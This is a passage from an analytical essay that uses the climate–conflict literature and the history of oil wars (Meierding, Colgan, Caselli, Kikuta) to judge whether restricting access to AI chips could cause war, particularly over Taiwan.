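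They then tested how many missing studies it would take to overturn their result by adding imaginary studies, each a copy of the least favourable one in their sample. Twenty copies lowered the average to 8.2 percent, and it took more than 80 to make it statistically indistinguishable from zero. This offers limited reassurance because imprecise studies get little weight, and in 2013 they had described the copied study as too imprecise to rule out a large effect. It would take fewer missing studies to overturn the result if those studies were precise.

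The critics had also run their own version of the meta-analysis, which kept only studies of civil conflict, included every main climate measure, and used the previous year's weather instead of the current year's. They found no clear effect. Hsiang and colleagues found mistakes in this work, including a line of code that looked for a variable named "TI" instead of "ti" and so dropped a large positive result. With the mistakes fixed, the critics' choices gave an average of 3.9 percent, with a standard error of 1.7. Adding the effects of the current and previous years gave 4.1 percent, or 11.2 percent for temperature alone. Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, admitted a minor coding error but stood by their main concerns. Those concerns had some basis, because even in their opponents' corrected figures, different choices about what to pool cut the average from 11 percent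 to about 4.

The two sides also disagreed about how to describe uncertainty. The critics reported the range that contains the middle 95 percent of effects and pointed out that it included zero. Hsiang and colleagues called this a basic error and gave the example of 100 people with ages spread evenly from 1 to 100. The average age is 50.5, and a statistician can be confident of it to within about six years, even though individual ages vary much more than that.

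Heat raises conflict on average, but the effect varies widely. In the 2013 meta-analysis, the middle 90 percent of effects on group conflict ranged from −5 to 32 percent, so in some places heat may have no effect or even reduce conflict. A forecast for a new place has to use this wide range rather than the average alone, and compute is further from the original studies than any new place would be.

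### Publication bias and the newer estimates

A meta-analysis can also mislead if researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results. To reduce this risk, Hsiang and colleagues included unpublished papers and checked whether studies with larger samples had statistically stronger results. A real effect should produce this pattern, because larger samples give more precise estimates. If researchers instead try different models until one gives a significant result, their findings will bunch just above the threshold for significance, whatever the sample size. Hsiang and colleagues found no sign of strong bias, but some significant results weakened or disappeared when they reran the analysis in a standard way, which suggests that a few researchers had picked favourable models, knowingly or not.

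The literature has since roughly doubled. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) repeated the meta-analysis with 80 studies and still found that extreme weather raises the risk of violence, but by less than previously estimated. For conflict between groups, they reported in a 2025 presentation that the median effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature was about 5 percent, about half the earlier figure. In *Climate change and conflict*, an article for a general audience, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel use the new estimates to project 4.9 to 9.8 percent more group conflict by 2050.

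Effects often shrink when the most striking results are published first, so the decline is some evidence of publication bias in the early work. It isn't proof, because the newer studies also cover different places and use data at different scales. Longer periods, for example, tend to give larger effects. Either way, the average effect of heat is probably real and modest. The new median is close to the 4 percent produced by the critics' choices in 2014, although the two figures cover different kinds of conflict.

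### Looking only where there is violence

All of these estimates depend on which places researchers study. *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, found that researchers tended to choose countries that were convenient to study, and that studies of a few cases concentrated on places already known for violence, with little regard to their exposure to climate change. Gleditsch had criticised the same fault twenty years earlier.

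The mistake is easiest to make when most countries suffer from scarcity, as in this invented example of 150 countries:

| | Conflict | Peace | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| No scarcity | 6 | 24 | 20% |

Scarcity is just as common among the countries at peace as in the 30 conflicts, but someone who studies only the conflicts will find it in 80 percent of them and may take it for a leading cause. Data on the conflicts alone can't show whether scarcity raises the risk of conflict, lowers it or has no effect. If 216 countries with scarcity had been at peace instead of 96, their risk would be 10 percent, and scarcity would seem to halve the risk. If only 24 had been at peace, their risk would be 50 percent.

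Studying violent places is less of a problem when researchers compare peaceful and violent years within them. *The impacts of climate variability on conflict risk in conflict-prone regions worldwide* makes this comparison for small areas of conflict-prone countries between 2000 and 2019. Its estimates may be sound for those countries, but they don't apply to peaceful ones, where the same weather may have no effect. Michelini (2025) reports that the risk of conflict was largely present before the drought (*Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*).

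The effect of climate on conflict also depends on other conditions. In Africa, heat raises the risk of conflict much less in richer countries, according to Burke, Ferguson and colleagues. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe studies in which a job guarantee in India weakened the link between poor rains and rebel violence, and irrigation in Indonesia weakened the one between rainfall and conflict. In the Sahel, dry weather drives herders onto farmland, but fewer clashes follow where herders have more representation in the national government. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes a study of data from 1950 to 2023 in which the risk rose especially once drought passed a critical threshold.

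Researchers are less sure how the effect works. If bad weather causes violence by ruining farmers, irrigation should prevent the violence, as it seems to in Indonesia. Yet Hsiang and colleagues cite a study of India in which dry years brought riots even in districts that got water from dams.

In 2019 a team led by the environmental scientist Katharine Mach asked 11 experts, including Burke, Buhaug and James Fearon, to judge the evidence as a whole. On average, they estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in only about 5 percent of armed conflicts over the past century (MIT Technology Review, *Soaring temperatures will substantially raise the risks of armed conflict*). Their estimates of the share of conflicts to which climate had contributed at all ranged from 3 to 20 percent (Hardy 2025, *The Environment as Casualty of War*). They thought other causes were far more influential,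 above all low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than data, but these experts had spent years attacking each other's methods, so their agreement on the ranking is some evidence for it.

### Measuring the effect of scarce compute

The climate estimates don't apply to compute. The leading explanations for them involve poor farmers and weak governments, much as Homer-Dixon's did, and a shortage of AI chips doesn't lead farmers to rebel. If it led to war, that would be through the decisions of a few leaders, which the climate studies hardly measure.

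Researchers studying compute also have no source of variation as random as the weather. The United States denies chips to countries it already considers dangerous, so even if those countries fought more after being cut off, the rivalry might explain both the denial and the fighting. Economists who study oil can reduce this problem by using the luck involved in discovering it.

The short history of the controls is even less help. The United States first imposed broad restrictions on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. Those restrictions have been in place during every Chinese manoeuvre around Taiwan since then, but also during every quiet month, so their presence can't explain why some months are tenser than others. The absence of war since 2022 is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 50 percent every year, there would be a 6 percent chance of four years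 of peace. The main reason to think the risk is far lower is that wars between major powers are rare, which we know from other cases.

Researchers therefore need other cases, and the climate dispute suggests how to choose them. They should start from the cause and collect every case in which one state cut another off from something vital, including cases where no conflict followed. For compute, this means looking beyond China. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on sales of AI chips to most of the world, including Switzerland and Poland. Governments complained, but none threatened force, and a new administration withdrew the rule in May. These cases show that denial isn't enough to cause conflict. But they involved friendly countries and a rule that never took effect, so they provide little evidence of how a rival would respond to lasting restrictions.

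The time scale also has to match. Climate researchers often use a single hot year to stand for decades of warming, and the International Growth Centre (IGC), which studies growth in poor countries, warns that people may respond differently to the two. A state might respond to a sudden loss of chips by drawing on its stocks and smuggling more. Ten years later, it might have its own fabs and no longer care about the loss, or have failed to build them and worry much more about falling behind.

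The conditions under which scarcity leads to conflict are a better guide to competition over compute than the average size of the effect. Bad weather seems most dangerous where people were already close to fighting and had few other ways to cope. If denial of compute works similarly, it is unlikely to turn friendly states into enemies. The main concern would be Taiwan, where China and the United States had a military dispute long before anyone trained AI models on Taiwanese chips. This is a hypothesis to test against closer analogies, since a drought in the Sahel and a chip embargo have little in common beyond scarcity.

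## Have states gone to war to seize oil?

Oil is a closer analogy to compute than rain or river water. Armies depend on it, rich and heavily armed states compete for it, and large reserves are concentrated in a few countries. If states go to war over resources, the history of oil is the most likely place to find examples.

### The case for oil wars

In *Resource Wars* (2001), Michael Klare, an American scholar of international security, made the best-known modern case that states will fight over oil. He argued that demand for oil grows with population and industry while the supply is limited, and that much of the remaining oil lies in unstable regions or in places that several states claim, such as the Persian Gulf, the Caspian Sea and the South China Sea. He also argued that governments treat oil as a matter of national security and so are willing to use force to protect their access to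 it. Klare expected competition for resources to replace Cold War ideological rivalry as a main cause of conflict. In *Oil and war do mix*, Matthew praised the book for its account of the links between oil, conflict and national security.

The idea that states fight over resources is older than the oil industry. In *Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, the political scientist Emily Meierding traces it to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations outgrow their food supply and that hungry groups then fight for land. By the end of the nineteenth century, geographers such as Friedrich Ratzel were applying similar reasoning to states. In 1972, Nazli Choucri and Robert North argued that growing populations and new technology make states look abroad for resources until their spheres of interest collide. They thought this had helped cause the First World War.

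Meierding finds two motives in these accounts. A state may fight out of need, because it can't survive without the resource, or out of greed, because the resource would make it rich. She thinks oil wars are easy to believe in partly because a conflict that doesn't fit one story usually fits the other. People could tell either story about compute too, since a state might fight for chips because it fears falling fatally behind or because TSMC's fabs are worth a fortune.

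Klare's argument mostly supports the first two premises behind the fear of war over compute, that the resource is vital and that it is scarce. Meierding accepts that oil is exceptionally valuable but disputes the other two premises, that force can secure the resource and that force is better than the alternatives.

### Meierding's count

In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding (2021) examined a century of conflict to find out whether states fought for oil or merely fought in places that had it. She started in 1912, about when she thinks oil became valuable enough to fight over. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, Meierding (2020) reports that between then and 2010, states clashed 180 times over territory that contained oil or gas, or was believed to. The clashes range from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to the two world wars. She sorted them by what the states were fighting for and how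 severe the conflict became.

| Category | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | A major conflict that a state starts mainly to acquire oil | 0 | None |
| Oil gambit | An attack on an oil-producing neighbour by a state that sees no other way to survive | 1 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 |
| Oil campaign | A drive for oil during a war that began for other reasons | A few | Britain in Mosul, 1918; Germany in the Caucasus, 1941–42 |
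| Oil spat | A minor clash over oil | Fewer than 20 | Greece and Turkey; China and Vietnam; Guyana and Venezuela |
| Red herring | A conflict in oil-bearing territory over something else | Most of the 180 | The Chaco War; the Iran–Iraq War |

The spats were brief, and most killed nobody. They usually involved states that were already hostile to each other, and none grew into a larger conflict. Meierding therefore didn't expect China's harassment of Vietnamese and Malaysian drilling rigs in the South China Sea to escalate over oil. She thought fisheries, shipping lanes or China's wish to dominate the region could still start a war there.

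Meierding studied only conflicts, a fault Gleditsch found in research on the environment. The fault matters less here because a state can't fight to seize oil where nobody thinks there is any. Her 180 clashes should therefore include every possible oil war, so she can reasonably use them to check whether states have fought any. But these cases alone can't show whether oil makes conflict more likely.

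Her count also depends on judgements about motive. She found that even the clashes that involved a desire for oil always had other motives too. That is probably true of most wars, since leaders seldom risk a war for a single reason. A category that requires oil to be the main motive will therefore contain few cases, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about which cases belong in it.

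### Why seizing oil rarely pays

Meierding thinks that people who expect oil wars make a basic mistake. They assume that a country gains as much from captured oil as from its own, as she explained in a 2016 article for Good Authority, a political science site. In fact, a conqueror faces four obstacles:

1. **Invasion costs.** Fighting can wreck the wells, pipelines and refineries that the attacker wants.
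2. **Occupation costs.** Local people may attack the occupying troops or sabotage the oil industry.
3. **International costs.** Other states may respond with condemnation, sanctions or military force, partly because they don't want one country to control too much of the world's oil.
4. **Investment costs.** Oil production needs a great deal of capital, often from foreign companies, and these companies avoid places where they don't know who will be in charge in ten years.

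These obstacles could explain why states seized gold, spices, salt and iron in earlier centuries but have not done the same with oil. By the time oil mattered, nationalism had made foreign rule harder to impose, and norms against conquest were emerging. Producing oil also takes more equipment and outside money than running a spice plantation, and states could usually buy the oil they needed. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* notes that states avoided classic oil wars both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145. If oil's value were enough to cause war, there should have been more of these wars when prices were high.

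The political scientist Ellis Goldberg thought Meierding was probably right about the costs, but objected in *Article Review 64* (2016) that nobody can know whether an oil war would be profitable without putting numbers on them. As an invented example, suppose an oilfield is worth $100 billion to its present owner. If war damage removes $20 billion, sabotage another $20 billion and a lack of investment $40 billion, the conqueror is left with $20 billion, from which it must pay for the invasion, the garrison and any sanctions. If each loss is half as large, it is left with $60 billion, and a quick war against a weak neighbour might be profitable.

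The costs therefore vary with the target and the attacker, as does their deterrent effect. They deter only leaders who expect them, so a government that underestimates the damage or resistance may attack even if the war is sure to lose money.

### The Chaco War and the Caucasus

From 1932 to 1935, Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco, a dry, thinly populated lowland between them. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, the discovery of oil at the Chaco's western edge escalated an old border dispute, and Bolivia's leaders became obsessed with a possible oil boom and a river port. Meierding calls the war a red herring. According to Goldberg's summary of her evidence, both governments apparently knew there was no oil in the territory they were fighting over.

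The oil story spread because people found it useful. The American senator Huey Long used it to attack Standard Oil, which he accused of being behind the war. Each government used it to win sympathy abroad, and Bolivia's opposition used it against President Daniel Salamanca. Many of these people knew it was false, according to *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*. Ordinary Bolivians eventually believed it because it explained a disastrous war that otherwise seemed senseless.

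Oil still played some part in the conflict. Bolivia has no coast and wanted a route to the Atlantic through the Paraguay River, partly to export oil it already had. Meierding accepts that transport routes for oil contributed to the war, but argues that Bolivia was not trying to capture oilfields.

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union is harder to classify. In July 1940 Hitler told his commanders that, after destroying the Soviet army, German troops would attack the Baku oilfields in the Caucasus, which produced 90 percent of Soviet oil. The historian Joel Hayward calls the need for oil a prime motive for the invasion in *Too Little Too Late*, and notes that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later admitted this.

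Meierding thinks that Germany drove for the Caucasus because it needed fuel for a war already under way, and that it would not otherwise have fought for the oil. Goldberg points out that invading the Soviet Union cut off oil Germany was already buying, since the Soviets had been a major supplier under the two countries' 1939 pact. Germany also sent a large part of its army towards Leningrad, far from any oilfield. Oil was probably one reason for the invasion, but it doesn't explain the whole plan.

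Oil does explain Germany's next offensive, Operation Blau, which began in June 1942. Its main objective was the oilfields at Maikop, Grozny and Baku, and a technical oil brigade of 15,000 men went with the troops, according to Financial History (2020). The Germans took Maikop in August, but most of its wells and equipment were already wrecked, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. They held it for only about five months. Grozny was 200 miles further on and Baku another 300, and Germany never reached Baku.

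Maikop is a good example of invasion costs, since Germany captured the territory but got very little oil. Germany had expected enough damage to bring an oil brigade, but it attacked anyway because it was desperate for fuel.

### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Iraq's eight-year war with Iran left it with large debts, which it depended on oil revenue to pay. From 1989, Kuwait helped keep oil prices low by producing more than its quota from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Iraq repeatedly asked Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates to cancel its debts and keep to their quotas, then invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

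Meierding thinks Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, invaded Kuwait mainly because he feared the United States. Many people concluded that he wanted Kuwait's oil. She accepts that he wanted to limit Kuwait's output and escape an economic crisis, but rejects the idea that he was simply greedy. Iraqi records that American forces seized in 2003 show he had long believed Washington was determined to contain Iraq and remove him. He assumed the Americans were encouraging Kuwait to overproduce oil and refuse Iraq debt relief. A meeting with the American ambassador, April Glaspie, did not change his mind, and he decided that taking Kuwait was his only remaining way to survive.

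*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) connects this fear to the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union withdrew from world affairs, Saddam predicted about five years of unchecked American power before Japan and Germany restored a balance. He feared that the United States and Israel would use those years to overthrow him. By the summer of 1990 he had decided that Kuwait's royal family was part of a plot to weaken Iraq's economy before an Israeli attack. Chardell therefore argues that Kuwait's oil was not an end in itself.

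Meierding is convincing about what Saddam believed but goes too far in concluding that fear of the United States, "not oil aspirations", caused the invasion. Saddam thought his enemies were using oil to ruin him, and he saw Kuwait's oil as a way out. If Kuwait had produced no oil, it could not have harmed Iraq in this way or rescued it. Oil was not the final goal, but it helped create what Fearon calls a commitment problem, because Saddam expected to grow weaker and trusted no assurance from Washington.

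Meierding names three conditions for an oil gambit. The attacker must believe that it faces a threat to its existence and that foreign oil would help it resist that threat. It must have an oil-producing neighbour that it can defeat, and it must have tried every other way to get more oil or revenue. She expects that few states will ever meet all three conditions.

If chips replace oil in this list, China comes closer to meeting the conditions than most states do, but still falls short. Its neighbour Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but China might not be able to defeat Taiwan or run its fabs. China also has other ways to get compute. The first condition depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Saddam took Kuwait's overproduction as evidence of an American plot. Chinese leaders have less to infer, because the United States openly restricts their access to chips. But they would have to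 see a threat to the survival of their state or government, which is much worse than falling behind in AI.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Meierding's definition leaves out some conflicts in which oil mattered a great deal. Goldberg objects that when a state such as Japan in 1941 seizes oil because it thinks its existence is at stake, describing its motive as survival doesn't show that states won't fight for oil. He also doubts that any serious scholar thinks modern states go to war over oil purely for profit. If he is right, Meierding has refuted the claim that states fight for oil out of greed more thoroughly than the claim that they fight for it out of need.

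Kelanic (2020) also gives more weight to states' need for oil in *Black Gold and Blackmail*, a study of how great powers protect themselves when a rival might cut off their supply. Kelanic finds that some went to war to seize oil territory, while others, such as Germany in the early Nazi years, relied on alliances or used less oil at home.

Meierding acknowledges that the two familiar stories, in which good people fight to survive and bad people fight for riches, leave out aggressors who believe they are fighting for survival. Her categories of campaign and gambit cover these cases, but also exclude them from her count of oil wars.

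Some of her red herrings are open to question too. When Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, it wanted to move the border in the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway that both countries used to reach the Gulf. Goldberg agrees with her about this aim but thinks she too easily dismisses the possibility that Iraq also wanted Khuzestan, Iran's main oil province. He cites the military analyst Kenneth Pollack, who argues that Saddam hoped to take much of the province but his army wasn't able to.

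Much of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Meierding has strong evidence that states at peace do not start major wars mainly to get oil. Leaders who feared losing their oil have sometimes attacked to secure it, but most of them were already at war. The first finding makes it less likely that a chip shortage would start a war between the United States and China. The second suggests that if they went to war over Taiwan for other reasons, chips and data centres could become targets. Meierding similarly thinks that, in a war for global dominance, the United States might cut off China's oil supply, and China might respond by invading Central Asia or Siberia.

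### Other paths from oil to war

States can also go to war because of oil without trying to capture it. The political scientist Jeff Colgan describes eight paths from oil to war, and fighting to acquire oil reserves is only one of them.

The link between oil and war that Jeff Colgan has studied most is petro-aggression, in which a state's own oil makes it more likely to attack others. Oil revenue lets a ruler buy weapons and reward supporters without depending on taxes. A failed war is then less likely to remove him from power, so he can take more risks abroad. The danger is greatest after a revolution, because revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, which repeatedly sent troops into Chad, fits this account well. Because the aggressor already has the oil, a study of states that attack to get oil will miss this effect.

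Oil can also lead to war when states fear that one of them will dominate the market. After Iraq took Kuwait, it controlled about a fifth of the world's known reserves, and Meierding accepts that the United States fought in 1991 partly to stop Iraq from keeping that share. A conflict that is an oil gambit for one side can therefore be a war to prevent market domination for the other.

Colgan's remaining paths from oil to conflict are less direct. Civil wars in oil-producing countries can draw in outsiders, and oil money can pay for insurgents abroad. States may fight over pipelines and shipping lanes. Resentment of foreign workers in oil states can help terrorists recruit, and states that need a producer's oil may be reluctant to join others in opposing that producer. *Oil and Military Intervention*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports evidence that other states intervene more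 often in civil wars in countries with oil. The intervening states are often oil importers, and they intervene more when a few large producers dominate the market.

Jaffe and Elass (2016), in *War and the Oil Price Cycle*, cite an estimate that 25 to 50 percent of interstate wars between 1973 and 2012 had some link to oil. This is compatible with Meierding's count of zero, because a war can be linked to oil without being fought mainly to acquire it. The wide range also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a link. Dag Harald Claes, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, takes a position close to Meierding's, that wars rarely begin because of energy resources.

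For compute, market domination is the most worrying path to war. If China took Taiwan, it would control the source of most of the best chips, a much larger share than Iraq's share of oil. The United States might fight to prevent this even if China had invaded for reasons unrelated to chips. Petro-aggression is less relevant because chip revenue goes mainly to private companies that depend on foreign customers and suppliers, and Taiwan's government isn't using it to fund attacks on other countries.

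### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face drug trafficking and terrorism charges (Pohlman, *Oil, Sovereignty, and Environmental Collapse*, 2026). Hours later, President Trump said that the United States would "take back the oil" and that American companies would invest billions of dollars in producing it. The administration then claimed indefinite control of Venezuela's oil sales (Council on Foreign Relations, *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*).

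This is a hard case for Meierding because the attacking government itself named oil as a motive. In 2003, by contrast, the Bush administration insisted it was not invading Iraq for oil, and Iraqis kept control of decisions about their oil industry. In *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, Meierding (2026) calls it shocking that the United States would break the norm against conquest explicitly for oil.

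She explains the raid with the same four costs. The United States limited invasion costs by striking Maduro's compound, air defences and a few other military targets, which left the oil industry undamaged. It limited occupation costs by keeping its forces offshore, where Venezuelans could not easily attack them. International costs were small because no state would confront the United States by force, and China, the only critic able to impose serious sanctions, had too little at stake in Venezuela to do so.

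Investment costs were still an obstacle. Venezuela was producing less than 1 million barrels a day, down from more than 3 million twenty years earlier, and restoring the old level would take about $100 billion over a decade. Oil prices were also low. ConocoPhillips called it premature to speculate about investing, and before the raid the head of Exxon Mobil had pointed out that Venezuela had expropriated the company twice. Meierding expects large investments only if Venezuela becomes stable and changes its laws. But terms generous enough to attract foreign companies could anger Venezuelans, who regard the oil revenue as theirs, which would make the country less stable. She concludes that the administration considered the costs of invasion and occupation but largely ignored the investment costs.

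Lawfare reports that the first $500 million from oil sales went to an American-controlled account in Qatar, and that about two-thirds of it soon went back to banks in Venezuela. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate that the arrangement was a short-term fix. It gave the United States power over how Venezuela could use its revenue, which is different from keeping the money.

The raid fits Klare's theory only in part. A great power used force and claimed a weaker country's oil, but Klare predicts conflict when oil is scarce. This raid came when oil was cheap and the attacker was the world's largest producer, so greed explains it better than need. The administration also wanted to remove Maduro, put pressure on Cuba, reduce immigration and strengthen American dominance in the region. Trump's words are good evidence that oil mattered, but not that it mattered most. Meierding notes in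 her book that leaders sometimes exaggerate an oil motive because voters like the idea of sharing the profits.

The raid doesn't fit any of Meierding's categories well. It was more serious than a spat, but it didn't become a major war. It was not a campaign within an existing war, and the United States was not fighting for survival. Meierding suspects the raid is an outlier, and admits that this would be best for both her theory and global stability.

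Even if it is, the raid shows a limit of the theory. Meierding's four costs are high for a state that has to conquer and hold a country, but a much stronger state can try to avoid most of them by removing a leader and pressuring whoever is left. This would be harder for China in Taiwan, which has a powerful protector. China also claims the island as territory to govern, so a short raid followed by control from offshore would not achieve its aim. The costs should therefore deter China more than they deterred the United States in Venezuela, unless Chinese leaders misjudge them.

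### Can belief in resource wars cause them?

Meierding warns that belief in oil wars could eventually cause them. If officials expect other states to seize oil, they may try to secure supplies for themselves and restrict trade. This antagonises other countries and makes it harder for them to buy what they need. Those countries may then do the same, until some state can get oil only by force.

People can also use the belief to justify policies they want for other reasons. In 1981, twenty years before he wrote *Resource Wars*, Klare dismissed talk of such wars as an excuse to expand the US Navy. The historian Roger Stern describes several panics over oil in American policy between 1908 and 1997 and argues that no real shortage caused them. Goldberg, who reviews Stern's work, finds this persuasive, with some doubts about the first panic, and agrees that people have often used fear of scarcity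 to promote aggressive foreign policies.

But Meierding's history counts against the strongest version of her warning. Many people have believed in oil wars for decades, and in 1981 Alexander Haig, then US secretary of state, announced that the era of the resource war had arrived. Yet Meierding finds no classic oil war in the century she studied. Belief alone was evidently not enough to cause one, probably because countries could still buy oil most of the time.

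The market for compute has already become less open. American export controls and China's drive to replace its foreign suppliers are the kind of measures Meierding fears, but talk of "the new oil" did not necessarily cause them. American officials could worry about what China would do with advanced chips without expecting anyone to fight over a chip factory. Pax Silica promotes trade among its members, but a country outside it may see a group of rivals securing supplies for themselves.

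The oil comparison could still do harm by making chips seem like something a state can capture and use. Meierding warns at the end of her article on Venezuela that more resource grabs may follow if leaders believe, despite the evidence, that conquest is profitable. The equivalent belief about compute would be that an army could take a fab and keep it running.

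## Where does a valuable resource raise the risk of conflict?

Meierding's count of clashes leaves out countries that have oil and stay at peace. Two statistical studies include these countries and map where the oil is. The first finds that oil raises the risk of conflict when it is near a border, and the second finds that it does so when it is in territory that more than one state can claim.

### Oil near a border

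The further an army advances from its own border, the longer its supply lines become and the more chances the defender has to stop it. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) builds a model on this observation. Two countries, A and B, lie side by side along a line. If either declares war, the border moves to a random point on the line, and each country keeps whatever is on its side of the new border.

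Suppose the two sides are equally strong, so the border is equally likely to move either way, and its shift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 km. A field 50 km inside A changes hands if the border moves more than 50 km into A, which has about a 40 percent chance of happening. For a field 500 km inside, the chance is under 1 percent.

Oil in country A near its border with country B gives B a reason to attack and A a reason to avoid war. The overall risk of war rises, because the losses from war usually far exceed the gains, so A was unlikely to attack anyway. In an invented example, the oil field is worth 1, and each country's other gains and losses from war vary from year to year around an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without oil, each country wants war in 2.3 percent of years, so the yearly risk is about 4.5 percent. If A then finds the field 50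 km from the border, B can expect to gain 0.4 in oil from a war, and it wants one in 11.5 percent of years. The figure for A falls from 2.3 percent to almost zero, and the total risk rises to 11.7 percent. If the field were 500 km from the border, the risk would hardly change.

When both countries have oil at the same distance from the border, each has as much to lose as to gain from a war, so the effects cancel out. The model therefore predicts the most conflict where only one country has oil or where one country's oil is closer to the border.

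Caselli and colleagues tested this on 606 pairs of countries that either share a border or lie within 400 miles across water. For each pair, they measured how far each country's nearest oil or gas field was from the other country, and counted the years after 1945 in which one used force against the other.

| Where the oil is | Yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
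| One country has it, right at the border | 11.6% |
| One country has it, very far from the border | About the same as with no oil |
| Both have it, one at the border and one very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have it, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

Conflict is three to four times as likely when only one country has oil and the oil lies very near the border as when neither country has any. Full-scale war is much rarer but follows a similar pattern. Its risk averages 0.4 percent a year and reaches 2.6 percent in the most dangerous arrangement.

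One concern is that a strong state might have insisted on a border that kept an oil field on its side, creating a grievance that could cause conflict later. Caselli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for borders older than the oil discoveries, for crooked borders that probably follow rivers or mountains, and for countries separated by sea, since governments don't negotiate where coastlines go. The main results mostly held.

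A more serious weakness is that the study mainly compares a country's conflicts with different neighbours, such as one with oil at the border and one without, and those neighbours may differ in other ways. When Caselli and colleagues instead compared the same pairs of countries over time, most estimates kept the same sign but were no longer statistically significant, because too few pairs had a relevant discovery or a change of border.

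### Oil that two states can claim

Two states are also more likely to claim the same ground when it lies near a border. Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, argues that conflict depends on such claims. Most pairs of states have nothing to bargain over, so Fearon's question of why states fight instead of striking a bargain doesn't apply to them. Among pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, only 1.6 percent had a military conflict in a given year between 1946 and 2001. Of the pairs without a conflict that year, 96 percent had no recorded dispute over land, sea or identity.

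Kikuta calls territory claimable if a state can claim it under prevailing international norms, and disputable if more than one state can. The definition ignores whether anyone has actually made a claim, since otherwise it would be circular to say that states claim what is claimable. Three kinds of territory count as disputable:

- **Lost lands**, which one state governs and another lost after June 1945, when governments signed the United Nations Charter. Former colonies don't count.
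- **Co-ethnic lands**, where a neighbouring state's main ethnic group lives without political representation.
- **Disputable seas**, where one state's continental shelf overlaps another's territorial waters or its exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which it alone may exploit resources.

To find out whether oil in such places causes conflict, Kikuta used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Politics, investment and possibly the threat of war affect how many wells companies drill. But for a given number of wells, it is largely luck whether companies find a giant field, one with over 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. Kikuta therefore held the number of wells constant and compared how conflict changed in pairs of states with and without a giant discovery. The variation in discoveries is then close to random, like the variation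 in weather that climate researchers use.

The data cover 777 pairs of neighbours from 1946 to 2012. Overall, giant discoveries had no significant effect on militarized interstate disputes. In disputable territory, however, they raised the yearly risk of a dispute by 11.69 percentage points, which would take a pair from the average risk of 4.6 percent to about 16 percent. Outside disputable territory, the estimated effect was close to zero, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 2 points.

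Several checks support a causal reading. The pairs with and without discoveries did not differ significantly beforehand, and the increase lasted for decades. Dry wells and small finds had much weaker effects. The result held when Kikuta excluded every discovery within 100 km of a border, so easy military access can't be the whole explanation. Kikuta suggests that Caselli and colleagues may have measured the effect of disputable territory, which is common near borders. That seems likely to explain part of their result, but neither study rules out an effect of distance.

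The extra conflict consisted mainly of clashes. Wars did not detectably increase, which fits Meierding's count. Discoveries in co-ethnic lands led to more militarized disputes. The estimate for disputable seas was the largest but very imprecise, because it rests on a few cases. In lost lands, discoveries revived diplomatic disputes but reduced military ones. Kikuta tentatively suggests that these states had already fought over the land and learned to be careful.

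### Why not share the oil?

Oil is easy to divide, so Fearon's puzzle applies. Kikuta offers two kinds of answer, the first of which is economic. Even if two states agree to share a field, each must stay armed to protect its part, and over many years this can cost more than a war. Companies are also reluctant to invest billions in platforms that a hostile navy could destroy, and the stronger state may obstruct drilling to keep its rival poor. Both states then have a valuable field that neither can use, and either may decide to fight for sole control.

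A second explanation is that people see oil as national wealth. Giving up even a small part of it looks like a betrayal to them, so splitting an oil field becomes politically impossible even when it is technically feasible.

If the economic answer is right, oil in disputable territory should go unused. Kikuta found that discoveries increased production and government revenue except in disputable territory. The states involved in those discoveries still increased their combined share of the world's military capability, with no extra money from the discovery to pay for it. Both answers predict this buildup, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The effect of a discovery was slightly larger when oil prices were high, which supports the economic answer, and slightly larger among democracies, which supports the nationalist one.

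Two gas fields in the East China Sea are stronger evidence for nationalism. Japan claims the seabed up to the median line between the two countries, and China claims it as far as the Okinawa Trough, which is much closer to Japan. China discovered the Pinghu field in 1983 and the Chunxiao field, 70 km to the south, in 1995. Both are on the Chinese side of the median line, but Pinghu is about 70 km from it and Chunxiao less than 5 km.

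Japan never objected to Pinghu, and a Japanese state bank offered $120 million in loans for its pipelines. Japan also did not react when China discovered Chunxiao. The dispute began in May 2004, when a Tokyo newspaper reported that China was building a platform there. Another reporter's image of China sucking up Japan's gas through a straw caught the public's attention. Japan asked for geological data to check whether the deposit crossed the line, and China refused. Japan then surveyed the area and authorised a company to drill. In September 2005, a Chinese warship pointed its gun at a Japanese patrol aircraft.

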